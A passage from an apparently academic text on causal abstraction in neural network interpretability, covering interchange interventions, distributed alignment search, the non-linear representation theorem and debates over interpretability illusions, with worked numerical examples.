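The measured indirect effect of a massive activation depends heavily on the replacement value. Replacing the activation with zero gives an enormous effect, while replacing it with its value from another text gives almost none, because the activation is nearly the same in both texts. The second result is correct by the definition of a mediator, since a constant can't pass on a change in the input, even when it is essential to the network.

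Information and causal importance can therefore come apart in both directions:

| Case | Carries information about the input? | Does intervening change the output? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information without mediation | yes | no | phrase boundaries in BERT, when the word to be predicted is visible |
| Causal importance without content | almost none | yes, if set to zero | massive activations in LLaMA2-7B |
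| Both | yes | yes | states for "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT |
| Neither | no | no | a unit stuck at zero that no later unit reads |

Replacing a state with its value from a different input is a better test for causal mediators than probing or setting activations to zero, because the output changes only if the state both varies with the input and affects later computation. Probing alone can't distinguish Othello-GPT's board states from BERT's phrase boundaries, since a probe can decode both. Setting activations to zero changes the output for both board states and massive activations, so it can't distinguish those either.

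That is still not enough for a vehicle in the strict sense, since a gun's firing pin would pass the same test. GPT-2's neurons for "nurse" and "man" likewise count only as mediators until someone shows that they can misrepresent something. An analyst could test this with a sentence such as "The nurse trimmed his beard and said that". If the model still predicted "she", and setting the neurons to their values for "man" corrected the prediction, that would be good evidence that they had misrepresented the nurse's gender. Vig and colleagues did not run this test, which would also need the usual checks that the intervention left other information unchanged.

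It is also hard to be sure that a state belongs in the first row of the table. If BERT stores phrase boundaries in two places, deleting them from one may change nothing, just as in the max example. A negative result is much stronger evidence when the analyst has removed the information from every layer where a probe can find it.

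## Matching a network to an algorithm through interventions

An indirect effect shows that a state affects the output, but not what the state contributes. To make a more specific claim using causal abstraction, the analyst writes down an algorithm that might solve the task, pairs each of its variables with a part of the network, and checks whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

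The standard example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two diamonds are like two smiling faces because both pairs match. A diamond with a square is like a smile with a frown because neither pair matches. Two diamonds are not like a smile with a frown because only the diamonds match. The obvious algorithm compares the first two objects, compares the last two, and then compares the results.

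### Algorithms as causal models

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for each one that computes its value from the values of others. For this task, let A₁ to A₄ be the objects, coded as 0 or 1. The remaining variables follow these rules:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise;
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise;
- C is 1 ("alike") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

Like the algorithm, a neural network is a causal model, with units as its variables and rules that depend on its weights. An analyst can therefore perform the same kind of intervention on both.

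An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but sets a variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. The result is written M_{X←X(s)}(b), where M is the model, X the variable, b the base and s the source. For example, on the base (1, 1, 0, 1), B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0. On a source that starts with (1, 0), B₁ is 0. Putting that value into the base run makes B₁ and B₂ equal, so C becomes 1.

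Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use such interventions to say when a system implements an algorithm. Their basic notion is constructive abstraction. Each variable X of the algorithm H gets its own set of variables in the network L. These sets don't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them. A function π_X translates the values in the set into a value of X. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

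τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_{ω(i)}).

Here L_i is the network after the intervention, Run gives the resulting values of all its variables, and τ translates those values using the functions π_X. On the right, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the outcome must therefore give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

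### A network built for the task

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and its first hidden layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore the size of the difference within the first pair, and h₃ + h₄ is the same for the second pair. The next layer and the output are

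k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂),
k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄,
y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

An output of 0 means "alike", and a positive output means "not alike".

The alignment map pairs B₁ with the two units h₁ and h₂ together, and counts B₁ as 1 when they are equal. It pairs B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and C with y. The k units have no counterpart in the algorithm. The interchange intervention from above then looks like this:

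| | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | not alike | not alike |
| Same, with h₁ and h₂ from a source starting (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | alike | alike |

In the second row, the sum before the cut at zero is −1.98. The match also holds for every other pair of inputs, because the later layers use only the two sums, h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. Each sum is 0 or 1, so there are four cases to check.

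The vehicle for "the first two are the same" is the joint state of h₁ and h₂, not either unit alone. By itself, h₁ indicates that the first object has a higher value than the second. The match also doesn't cover states that no input produces. If someone set h₁ and h₂ both to 1 by hand, the two units would be equal, but the network would treat the first two objects as very different.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that any such alignment amounts to three simplifications. In this network, the analyst ignores the k units, merges h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and merges the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value "different". The last step loses information about which object had the higher value, but nothing later in the network depends on it.

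### Why trained networks need a rotation

Training rarely gives each variable its own group of units. When Geiger and others trained a network on this task, they could not find separate groups that matched the variables well. A variable may be spread over units that also carry other variables.

Suppose a network stores two variables, p and q, in two units with activations

a = (p + q)/√2 and b = (p − q)/√2.

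In the base run, p is 0 and q is 1, so a is about 0.71 and b is about −0.71. In the source run, both variables are 1, so a is about 1.41 and b is 0. An analyst who wants to change only p might copy the value of unit a from the source run. The units are then about 1.41 and −0.71, which corresponds to p = 0.5 and q = 1.5, so the intervention moves p only halfway and also changes q. The analyst can instead swap the activation vector's value along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which is p itself. This changes p to 1 and leaves q at 1.

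A bad choice of units can make a correct hypothesis look false. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network that computes whether both of its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden activations, adds them and subtracts 1.8. A positive result means "yes". The input (0, 1) produces the hidden activations −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) produces 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first activation from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "no", but the algorithm predicts "yes" because both of its variables are now 1. If the analyst undoes the rotation before swapping, the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange.

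This is why Geiger, Harding and Icard add a second notion, abstraction under translation. The analyst may first re-describe the network's variables with a reversible function t, such as a rotation, and then look for a constructive abstraction of the re-described network, t(L). They propose that a system implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of t(L) for some permitted t. The choice of permitted functions matters because, with no restriction, nearly every network would implement every algorithm.

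### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can find the right rotation of a large layer by eye. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network, and choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer, and a number of dimensions for the variable to occupy.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, use the algorithm to work out the answer for the base input when the variable takes its source value.
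3. Start with an arbitrary rotation. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two activation vectors, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotate back and finish the run.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the rotation slightly to bring them closer. Repeat with further pairs.
5. Count how often the two agree. This proportion is the interchange intervention accuracy.

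If the columns of a matrix R are the chosen directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, the swap in step 3 is

h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base).

The term in brackets is the difference between the source and base vectors along those directions, and the rest of the base vector stays the same. When the algorithm has several variables, each has its own directions and may take its value from a different source.

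Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied this to a network with three hidden layers that had learned the two-pairs task perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. Each object was represented by a random list of numbers. They tried several algorithms, all of which give the right answers. The table shows the accuracies for layers of 16 units with eight dimensions swapped. Guessing would score about 50%.

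| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The first layer evidently computes whether each pair matches. By the third layer those separate results are no longer available to swap, presumably because the network has already combined them. An algorithm that keeps the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end fits badly everywhere. It gives exactly the same answers, so tests of the network's outputs could not have distinguished the two algorithms. The rotation also mattered. When a search was limited to whole units in the first layer, the best match it found scored 60%.

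These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs that trained the rotation, so they may be slightly too high. But a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise the 640,000 training examples. A more serious worry is that the search might find the desired effects in any network. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried it on untrained networks with random weights, accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A perfect score is therefore stronger evidence that the network matches the algorithm when the layer has 16 units than when it is huge.

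*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later changed the search to learn the number of dimensions and scaled the method up to the language model Alpaca. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the search in arguing that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition.

### Reading the accuracy score

A middling score can mean that the algorithm is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to judge whether "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" is true, where each part is a simple statement. They looked for the final answer in a middle layer and found a match with 78% accuracy. When they sorted the inputs by which ones could be swapped successfully, almost all those in the well-explained group had "o₁ and o₂" false. The final answer for such inputs is just o₃, so a state that tracks only o₃ can be mistaken for one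 that tracks the answer. The 78% accuracy is consistent with this explanation, since a state carrying only o₃ would score about 81% if each part is true half the time. They then added a variable for "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm, found a near-perfect match for it, and recovered the rest of the computation by repeating the procedure.

A perfect match between a network and an algorithm can also mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi". Their algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. The match was perfect in the ninth layer. They then searched within the directions for entailment and found that some of them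 encoded the identity of one word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. So BERT had stored the two words separately, and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation between them. The same check on the two-pairs network scored 51%, so that network had discarded the objects and kept only whether they matched.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found an even clearer case in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, where they trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. An algorithm with a single variable for the total fitted perfectly at every layer, including early layers where other tests indicated that the model had not yet added the numbers. Swapping enough activations to transfer all three numbers also transfers their total.

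Even a good match to a sensible algorithm may rely on connections that the model doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how this can happen. Suppose one direction separates inputs by some property, and an unrelated direction pushes the output one way or the other. A learned map can tie these directions together, so that swapping the property also pushes the output. To demonstrate this, they trained a map on an absurd rule, that male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". The language model Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, but their interventions on the subject's gender strongly shifted the number of the verb.

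They found the same pattern for a more plausible rule. In two-digit addition, the tens digit depends on whether the ones digits carry. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible map found one. Removing the two dimensions identified by that map lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions, because other components could have compensated for their loss. The geometry is stronger evidence, because the direction that separated carrying from non-carrying sums was orthogonal to the one that changed the answer, and on ordinary inputs the model stayed in a region where the second direction had no effect. By contrast, when they mapped genuine subject-verb agreement in the same way, the inputs already lay in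 the regions that produced the corresponding verbs.

### Inheriting content from a causal role

A sound match suggests what a hidden state stands for. Geiger, Harding and Icard begin with the algorithm and assume that its inputs already have contents. For example, A₃ and A₄ might stand for the expressions on two faces, and C for the verdict. B₂ then satisfies Harding's three criteria for representing "these faces have the same expression". Its value depends on whether the expressions match, and C depends on that value to be correct. B₂ can also be wrong, because if someone sets it to 0 when both faces are smiling, the verdict will usually be false.

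So B₂ has its content because of its place among the other variables in the algorithm. The match establishes that units h₃ and h₄ have the same place in the network, so they jointly represent that the faces have the same expression. In a trained network, a set of directions would have this content, rather than a pair of units.

This account explains how a hidden state can represent a relation that nobody labelled during training, and it requires much more than a correlation. But like Shea's account of clusters, it assumes that the network's inputs and outputs already have contents. If the inputs stood only for numbers, B₂ would stand for "these numbers are equal".

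The three-number case also shows that a match in effects is not quite enough to establish that a state represents a content. On a simple reading of the argument, the early layers of GPT-2 would represent the total before the model has added anything, when they contain only the numbers from which it can be worked out. The obvious repair is to let a state inherit a content only if no finer-grained algorithm fits equally well. Geiger, Wu and colleagues in effect tested this when they looked for single words inside the entailment directions. A parasite feature needs a different repair. It has the right effects when an analyst intervenes, but it should fail Harding's second criterion because the model doesn't use the information in its normal operation.

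### When the match is imperfect

A network that matches the algorithm perfectly makes mistakes only when someone intervenes on it, but real networks also make mistakes without intervention. These mistakes are harder to fit into the account than they seem.

Suppose the inputs to the hand-built network are shades of grey from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and each unit in its first layer subtracts an extra 0.1 before the cut at zero. If the first pair of shades is 0.50 and 0.45, h₁ and h₂ are now both 0, as they would be for identical shades. When the two shades in the second pair are identical, the network therefore wrongly answers "alike". Replacing the values of h₁ and h₂ with those produced by a pair of clearly different shades corrects the answer. It is natural to say that the two units misrepresented the first pair as the same.

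But another algorithm fits this network without exception. It tests whether two shades are at most 0.1 apart, instead of whether they are the same. Under that algorithm, the units had the correct value for 0.50 and 0.45, and the intervention that corrected the answer gave them an incorrect one. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that whenever a network deviates from a simple algorithm, one can write a messier one that includes the deviations, and strictly speaking the network implements the messier one. This is the disjunction problem again, with algorithms in place of correlations. Pîslar and colleagues construct such algorithms deliberately, by combining several simple algorithms and letting the input determine which one applies, because the combination describes the middle layers of their adding network more accurately.

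Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm anyway. One is that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. The simple algorithm is then an ideal that these corrections pull the network towards, even if it hasn't reached it. The other is that generally attributing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. They imagine a child who has learned to compare shapes and faces and then meets arrows pointing up or down. If the child has the general algorithm, it should work for arrows too, whereas a list of past answers with their exceptions gives no basis for predicting how the child will handle arrows.

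They conclude that it seems we can speak of misrepresentation only if we can favour some abstractions over others that may be more accurate. That seems right, but the appeal to prediction justifies doing so only when the mistakes are isolated. An analyst who rewrites the algorithm after every stray error will probably overfit. The grey network's mistakes, however, follow a rule. "At most 0.1 apart" is hardly more complicated than "the same", and it better predicts the network's answers for new shades. If only prediction mattered, the analyst should adopt the algorithm with the 0.1 threshold and no longer count those answers as errors.

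The appeal to correction works better here because it uses a standard independent of the match between network and algorithm. If people trained the network on labels for exact sameness, its failure to separate 0.50 from 0.45 is a mistake that further training would push it to correct. The same weights would be correct if people wanted the network to ignore slight differences in lighting.

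## Which matches between network and algorithm should count

Every match between a network and an algorithm depends on an alignment map, and a flexible enough map might produce a match even when the network does not implement the algorithm. Philosophers discussed the same problem for physical systems in general long before researchers applied causal abstraction to trained networks.

### The rock and the traffic light

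Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) attacked the idea that a system implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees, one degree a minute. A traffic light's program goes from green to amber to red and back to green. If we map 10 and 13 degrees to green, 11 to amber and 12 to red, then by that standard the rock has run the program. With other mappings, it would have run almost any program.

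David Chalmers replied that the map must preserve causal relations as well as the order of events. Pressing the pedestrian button makes a traffic light change early, but nothing one could do to the rock has a corresponding effect under the map. He also required the computation's state to have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

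Causal abstraction turns this reply into a precise test by requiring interventions on the network to have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a recent theorem about neural networks revives the old argument in a stronger form, because the matches it establishes also satisfy this causal condition.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

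The theorem comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves the same task, and the match holds for every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts and digital images.
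2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation vector.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer almost certainly satisfies the second, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They also found no duplicates when they ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network. The third can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, though this seems rare.

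We can illustrate the proof with a network that receives two bits and answers "yes" only if both are 1. We number its four possible inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, from 1 to 4. One layer has two units and gives each input a different activation vector. The analyst chooses a map that sends the vector for input 1 to (1, 1), the vector for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Either number in a pair now identifies the input, so the first can stand for any variable in any algorithm, while the second preserves the rest of the information.

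Suppose an algorithm stores the first bit in a variable V and outputs "yes" if V and the second bit are both 1. Let the base be 01 (number 2) and the source 10 (number 3). Swapping the first number gives (3, 2). In the algorithm, the swap sets V to 1 and leaves the second bit at 1, so the output should be "yes". No input produces (3, 2), so the analyst can have the map translate it back into any unused activation vector, and picks one for which the network outputs "yes".

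A rival algorithm sets V to 1 if the two bits are equal, and answers "yes" if V and the second bit are both 1. It is also right about all four inputs. But V is 0 for the source 10, so after the same swap the answer should be "no". The analyst only has to translate (3, 2) into a vector for which the network answers "no", and the unchanged network then matches the rival perfectly. There are twelve mixed pairs like (3, 2), so the map amounts to a table with twelve entries, which the analyst has filled in with the algorithm's answers.

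The full proof does this layer by layer for an infinite list of inputs. It works because a continuous space has far more points than any list, so there are always enough unused vectors.

Chalmers could object that the re-described numbers are not parts of the system in any ordinary sense. That seems right, but allowing only the physical units would rule out too much, because trained networks often spread a variable over many units, which is why alignment search needs rotations. The test has to allow some re-descriptions, but the theorem shows that allowing all of them makes it worthless.

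### Can anyone learn such maps?

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that one could find it from examples. Sutter and colleagues tried to find such a map from examples using increasingly flexible types of map, from whole units to rotations to non-linear reversible neural networks.

In their first task, the one with two pairs of objects, rotations reproduced the earlier pattern, in which the match gets much worse by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so an analyst who relied on them would lose the evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. Even on untrained networks, the most complex maps scored over 80%, when guessing gives about 50%.

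Another experiment is more informative because the right answer was known in advance. The task was to determine, from three pairs of objects, whether the middle pair matched along with at least one of the outer pairs. One algorithm for this task computes "first and middle" and "middle and last", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "first or last", then checks whether both that and the middle match are true. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables there.

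| Network | Algorithm tested | Rotation, from layer 2 | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to use the first algorithm | first | perfect | nearly perfect |
| Trained to use the first algorithm | second | about 75% | nearly perfect |
| Trained to use the second algorithm | first | about 65% | perfect |
| Trained to use the second algorithm | second | perfect | perfect |

Rotations identified the correct algorithm both times, while the non-linear maps could not distinguish the two algorithms. This is good evidence for rotations, but the test favoured them because training had placed each variable in its own group of units, where any linear method should find it. The result doesn't show that rotations would succeed on a network that had learned a non-linear code on its own.

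The third task used sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, for the order in which the names recur. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. Non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives correct answers. They are presumably possible because every test involves a swap, which gives the map a chance to supply the answer.

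The untrained result came from test sentences that were new but reused names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested entirely different names, they could no longer find a match in the untrained model with 410 million parameters. In the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well.

Geiger, Harding and Icard stress how hard it was to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees, and say that even reversible networks with many layers failed. They don't name a task, but their description fits only one of the results. In the task with two pairs, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. A map trained on 1,000 swaps reproduced those swaps over 99% of the time, but with 1,280,000 swaps it never got above 55%, even on its training swaps. The information was still in the network,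 but the layers had pushed inputs with the same two verdicts so close together that the map couldn't separate them. The maps for the other algorithms and for the names were learnable, although training was sometimes delicate. So one can't dismiss the theorem as a purely theoretical possibility.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Allowing only linear maps does not remove every problem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how an intervention along a single direction can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use.

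Suppose a layer has two units. The first, x₁, carries the input, but nothing later reads it. The second, x₂, is always 0, and the output equals x₂. The output is therefore 0 whatever the input is. An analyst now takes the base vector (0, 0) and the source vector (1, 0), and patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's value along v is 1/√2 and the base's is 0, so the patched vector is

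(0, 0) + (1/√2 − 0) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5).

The output rises from 0 to 0.5 even though the diagonal direction doesn't carry the input to the output. The direction varies with the input because of one unit, x₁, and affects the output because of another, x₂.

Copying the whole source vector into the base gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0.5, −0.5) and an output of −0.5. By the usual definition, both diagonals are mediators, and their indirect effects always cancel in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues accept this as a possible description but find it implausible that real layers contain so many pairs of perfectly cancelling mediators.

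Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in MLP blocks. A block has far more units than its output has entries, so many directions in its activations have no effect on later layers. If the block lies between two components that communicate some information, its units will probably also vary with that information. In GPT-2 small, alignment search found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer played a negligible part in the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, which held up when they traced how other components wrote and read it. They still support patching, but advise doing this kind of tracing as well.

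Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such cases illusions. To detect them, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into the part that later weights can read and the part they can't, and check whether patching the readable part alone has a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues argue that this test also classes good directions as illusions. In their example, three units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal to the output. Patching its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the readable part of that unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone raises the output only to 1.8.

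This counterexample works only if the readable part is not rescaled. The patching formula is meant for directions of length 1, but the readable part has a length of only about 0.45. If it is rescaled to length 1, patching along it gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues do rescale, and expect this to make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. Rescaling makes no difference in the two-unit example, because the readable part is x₂ alone and patching x₂ has no effect at any scale.

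Their other arguments are better. A layer's activations normally vary in some ways that later weights ignore, so an unreadable part is not by itself a sign that something is wrong. The evidence from GPT-2 is also weak by the standard of alignment search. In the MLP layers, patching the supposed name direction produced the algorithm's predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the patch shifted the scores of the two names, and those scores can shift a good deal without changing which name scores higher.

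So the real example may be less alarming than the original paper's title suggests, but the two-unit case is still a good warning. Patching a single direction there is useful to someone who only wants to control the output, but it doesn't explain the network's ordinary behaviour, because the output never depended on the input. An easy precaution is to patch the whole vector as well, and to be suspicious if patching a single direction has a larger effect than patching all of them together.

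### States the network never visits

Also, no input produces the patched vector (0.5, 0.5), since x₂ is normally 0. Grant and colleagues have raised this as a general problem for interventions. If a patched state is outside the range a network normally produces, the later layers may respond in ways that reveal little about ordinary inputs. The theorem's proof makes full use of this, because every mixed pair in it is a state that no input produces.

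Interchange interventions always copy values within the normal range, but the resulting vector can fall outside it. Wu and colleagues say that these interventions stay within the normal range by construction, but in their own three-unit network, normal vectors have the form (x, 0, x), and a sensible patch of the third unit gives (1, 0, 5). This does no harm because the first unit has no effect on the output.

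An unusual state can be useful, as when Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT to represent boards that no legal game could reach. They chose each edit to change a probe's reading of one square, and the legal moves for the edited board provided an independent check. In the theorem, the analyst chooses the patched state because of the answer it leads to, so that answer cannot serve as an independent check.

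When a real input has the combination of values that a swap should create, one can compare the patched state with the state that input produces. In the hand-built network for the two pairs, the swap in the earlier example gave the first layer the values 1, 0, 0, 1, and the input (1, 0, 0, 1) produces the same values. This check is useful, but a contrived map could pass it. In the two-bit example, the analyst could translate (3, 2) into a vector very close to the one for 11, and the network would output "yes" as required. For the rival algorithm, a vector very close to the one for 01 would work. Every patched state would then look normal, and the oddity would show only in the map.

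### Learned searches on untrained models

In March 2026, Rozner and Shain argued in *Perturbation* that alignment search is both too expressive and not expressive enough. Even linear versions find structure in untrained models, yet they miss non-linear codes. Using a more flexible map to capture those codes worsens the problem of finding structure in untrained models.

For the first fault, Rozner and Shain cite *Interpretability at Scale*, in which the search had substantial effects even when the model was randomly initialised or the target words were irrelevant to the task. They also cite CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks that added controls for this. With those controls, alignment search was on average less selective than simpler methods, including one that takes the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. Rozner and Shain attribute this to the search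 being trained on the same effect that it reports.

Their alternative, which uses no map, is to train a model briefly on one altered sentence, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks", and see in which other sentences "glam" becomes more likely than "duck". If the change spreads mainly to other sentences about the animal, the model presumably treats those uses alike. They also tested the ending "-er", which makes a noun in "teacher" and a comparison in "taller". The method separated the two uses with scores of 0.74 to 0.89 in five trained models and 0.51 to 0.54 in untrained versions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

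This clean contrast shows that a method can find linguistic structure in trained models without also finding it in random ones. But the method only shows that a model generalises across certain uses when it learns something new. It doesn't identify which internal state is responsible or what later layers do with it, so it can't replace alignment search for someone who wants to find a vehicle. A simple comparison of activation vectors also separated the two endings better, at least when Rozner and Shain chose the best layer in hindsight, though such a comparison is purely correlational.

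If an untrained model scores as high as a trained one, the score alone is uninformative, though the trained model's match may still be genuine. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with probes, and a similar remedy works. The analyst should run the same search on an untrained copy and on an irrelevant rule, and rely only on the difference in scores.

### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction is to linear maps, which seems a sensible first choice but a poor definition of which matches count. Rotations picked out the right algorithm in the task with three pairs, and as Pythia learned the task with names, their scores rose roughly in step with its accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model in which a causal variable clearly had a non-linear code. But small recurrent networks do use such codes, and the dormant pathway needs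 only a diagonal line, which linear maps allow. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so some of the success may have come from the map. They lean towards linear maps for the task with names, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

Some philosophers would restrict vehicles to natural properties of the system. The intuition is right, since the table in the theorem isn't natural, but the restriction doesn't solve the problem without a test for naturalness. A more practical version is to require, as Mallory does, that the network's own operations respond to the proposed vehicle. This excludes x₁ in the two-unit example but not the diagonal, because the output does change with the diagonal. We therefore also need to check whether the part that the network responds to ever varies on normal inputs.

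Another proposal is to determine what the states represent first, and then allow only maps that respect those contents. Shea's account could help here, because an untrained network has no history of success that would give its states content. But the theory of content has to be independent of the algorithm. If a state gets its content from its role in the algorithm, as on Geiger, Harding and Icard's own account, then that content can't help decide which algorithm the network implements.

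*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests taking the hypotheses from linguistic theory, such as rules for vowel harmony. This would reduce the number of algorithms that researchers test, and might well make the results more interesting. It does little to restrict the maps between network and algorithm, and an unrestricted map will fit an implausible rule as easily as one from linguistic theory.

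Testing the map on new inputs is more promising, because a table of answers can't handle inputs that are not in it. But the result depends on how the inputs are new. New names exposed the match with untrained Pythia, while new sentences with old names did not. The non-linear maps for the three pairs could also match the wrong algorithm on test inputs they had never seen, because the rule they had to learn was simple and the layer contained the information required to apply it.

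No finite set of tests can guarantee that a network matches an algorithm on every input, either. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online discussion, describes a network that matches an algorithm on inputs 1 to *n*. A second network could always behave identically on those inputs but violate the algorithm on the next one. Analysts therefore need some assumption about how networks behave between and beyond the tested cases, as scientists do in other fields.

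The remaining criterion is the simplicity of the map between network and algorithm. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, and even before training began. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and the model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The simplest map that works is therefore more informative than the best score. However, researchers have not agreed on how to weigh simplicity against accuracy, and those who worked on probes never settled the same question. A reasonable rule of thumb is to distrust a map that is complex enough to carry out the algorithm by itself.

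### Cheap implementation and good explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They allow that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map, because such a map gives an analyst complete control, in principle, over everything the algorithm mentions. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried, or after further training, rather than just understand a fixed list of inputs and outputs. For this, the algorithm must be encoded in a form native to the system.

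They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the task with two pairs. Its variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ records whether the pairs are alike, which it computes in a single step from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and nothing in the circuit uses D₁.

The familiar algorithm instead has a variable for each pair, B₁ and B₂, and compares them at the end. One can still find both in the circuit. B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. For the base (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. Suppose the analyst sets B₁ to 0 and keeps B₂ at 0. Then D₁ must be 0 and D₂ must differ from it, so D₂ becomes 1 and the output changes to "alike". The algorithm gives the same output, and the match is equally good for all other inputs. But the circuit never compared B₁ with B₂, since the comparison was already made in the map that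 converts their values into settings of D₁ and D₂, with D₂ set to the result.

It seems right that this circuit doesn't solve the task in the way the algorithm describes, but it's less clear whether generalisation explains why. The circuit and the algorithm give the same answer for every combination of 0s and 1s, so both will still succeed if someone replaces the faces with arrows and codes them as 0 and 1. Good performance on new inputs therefore can't distinguish them.

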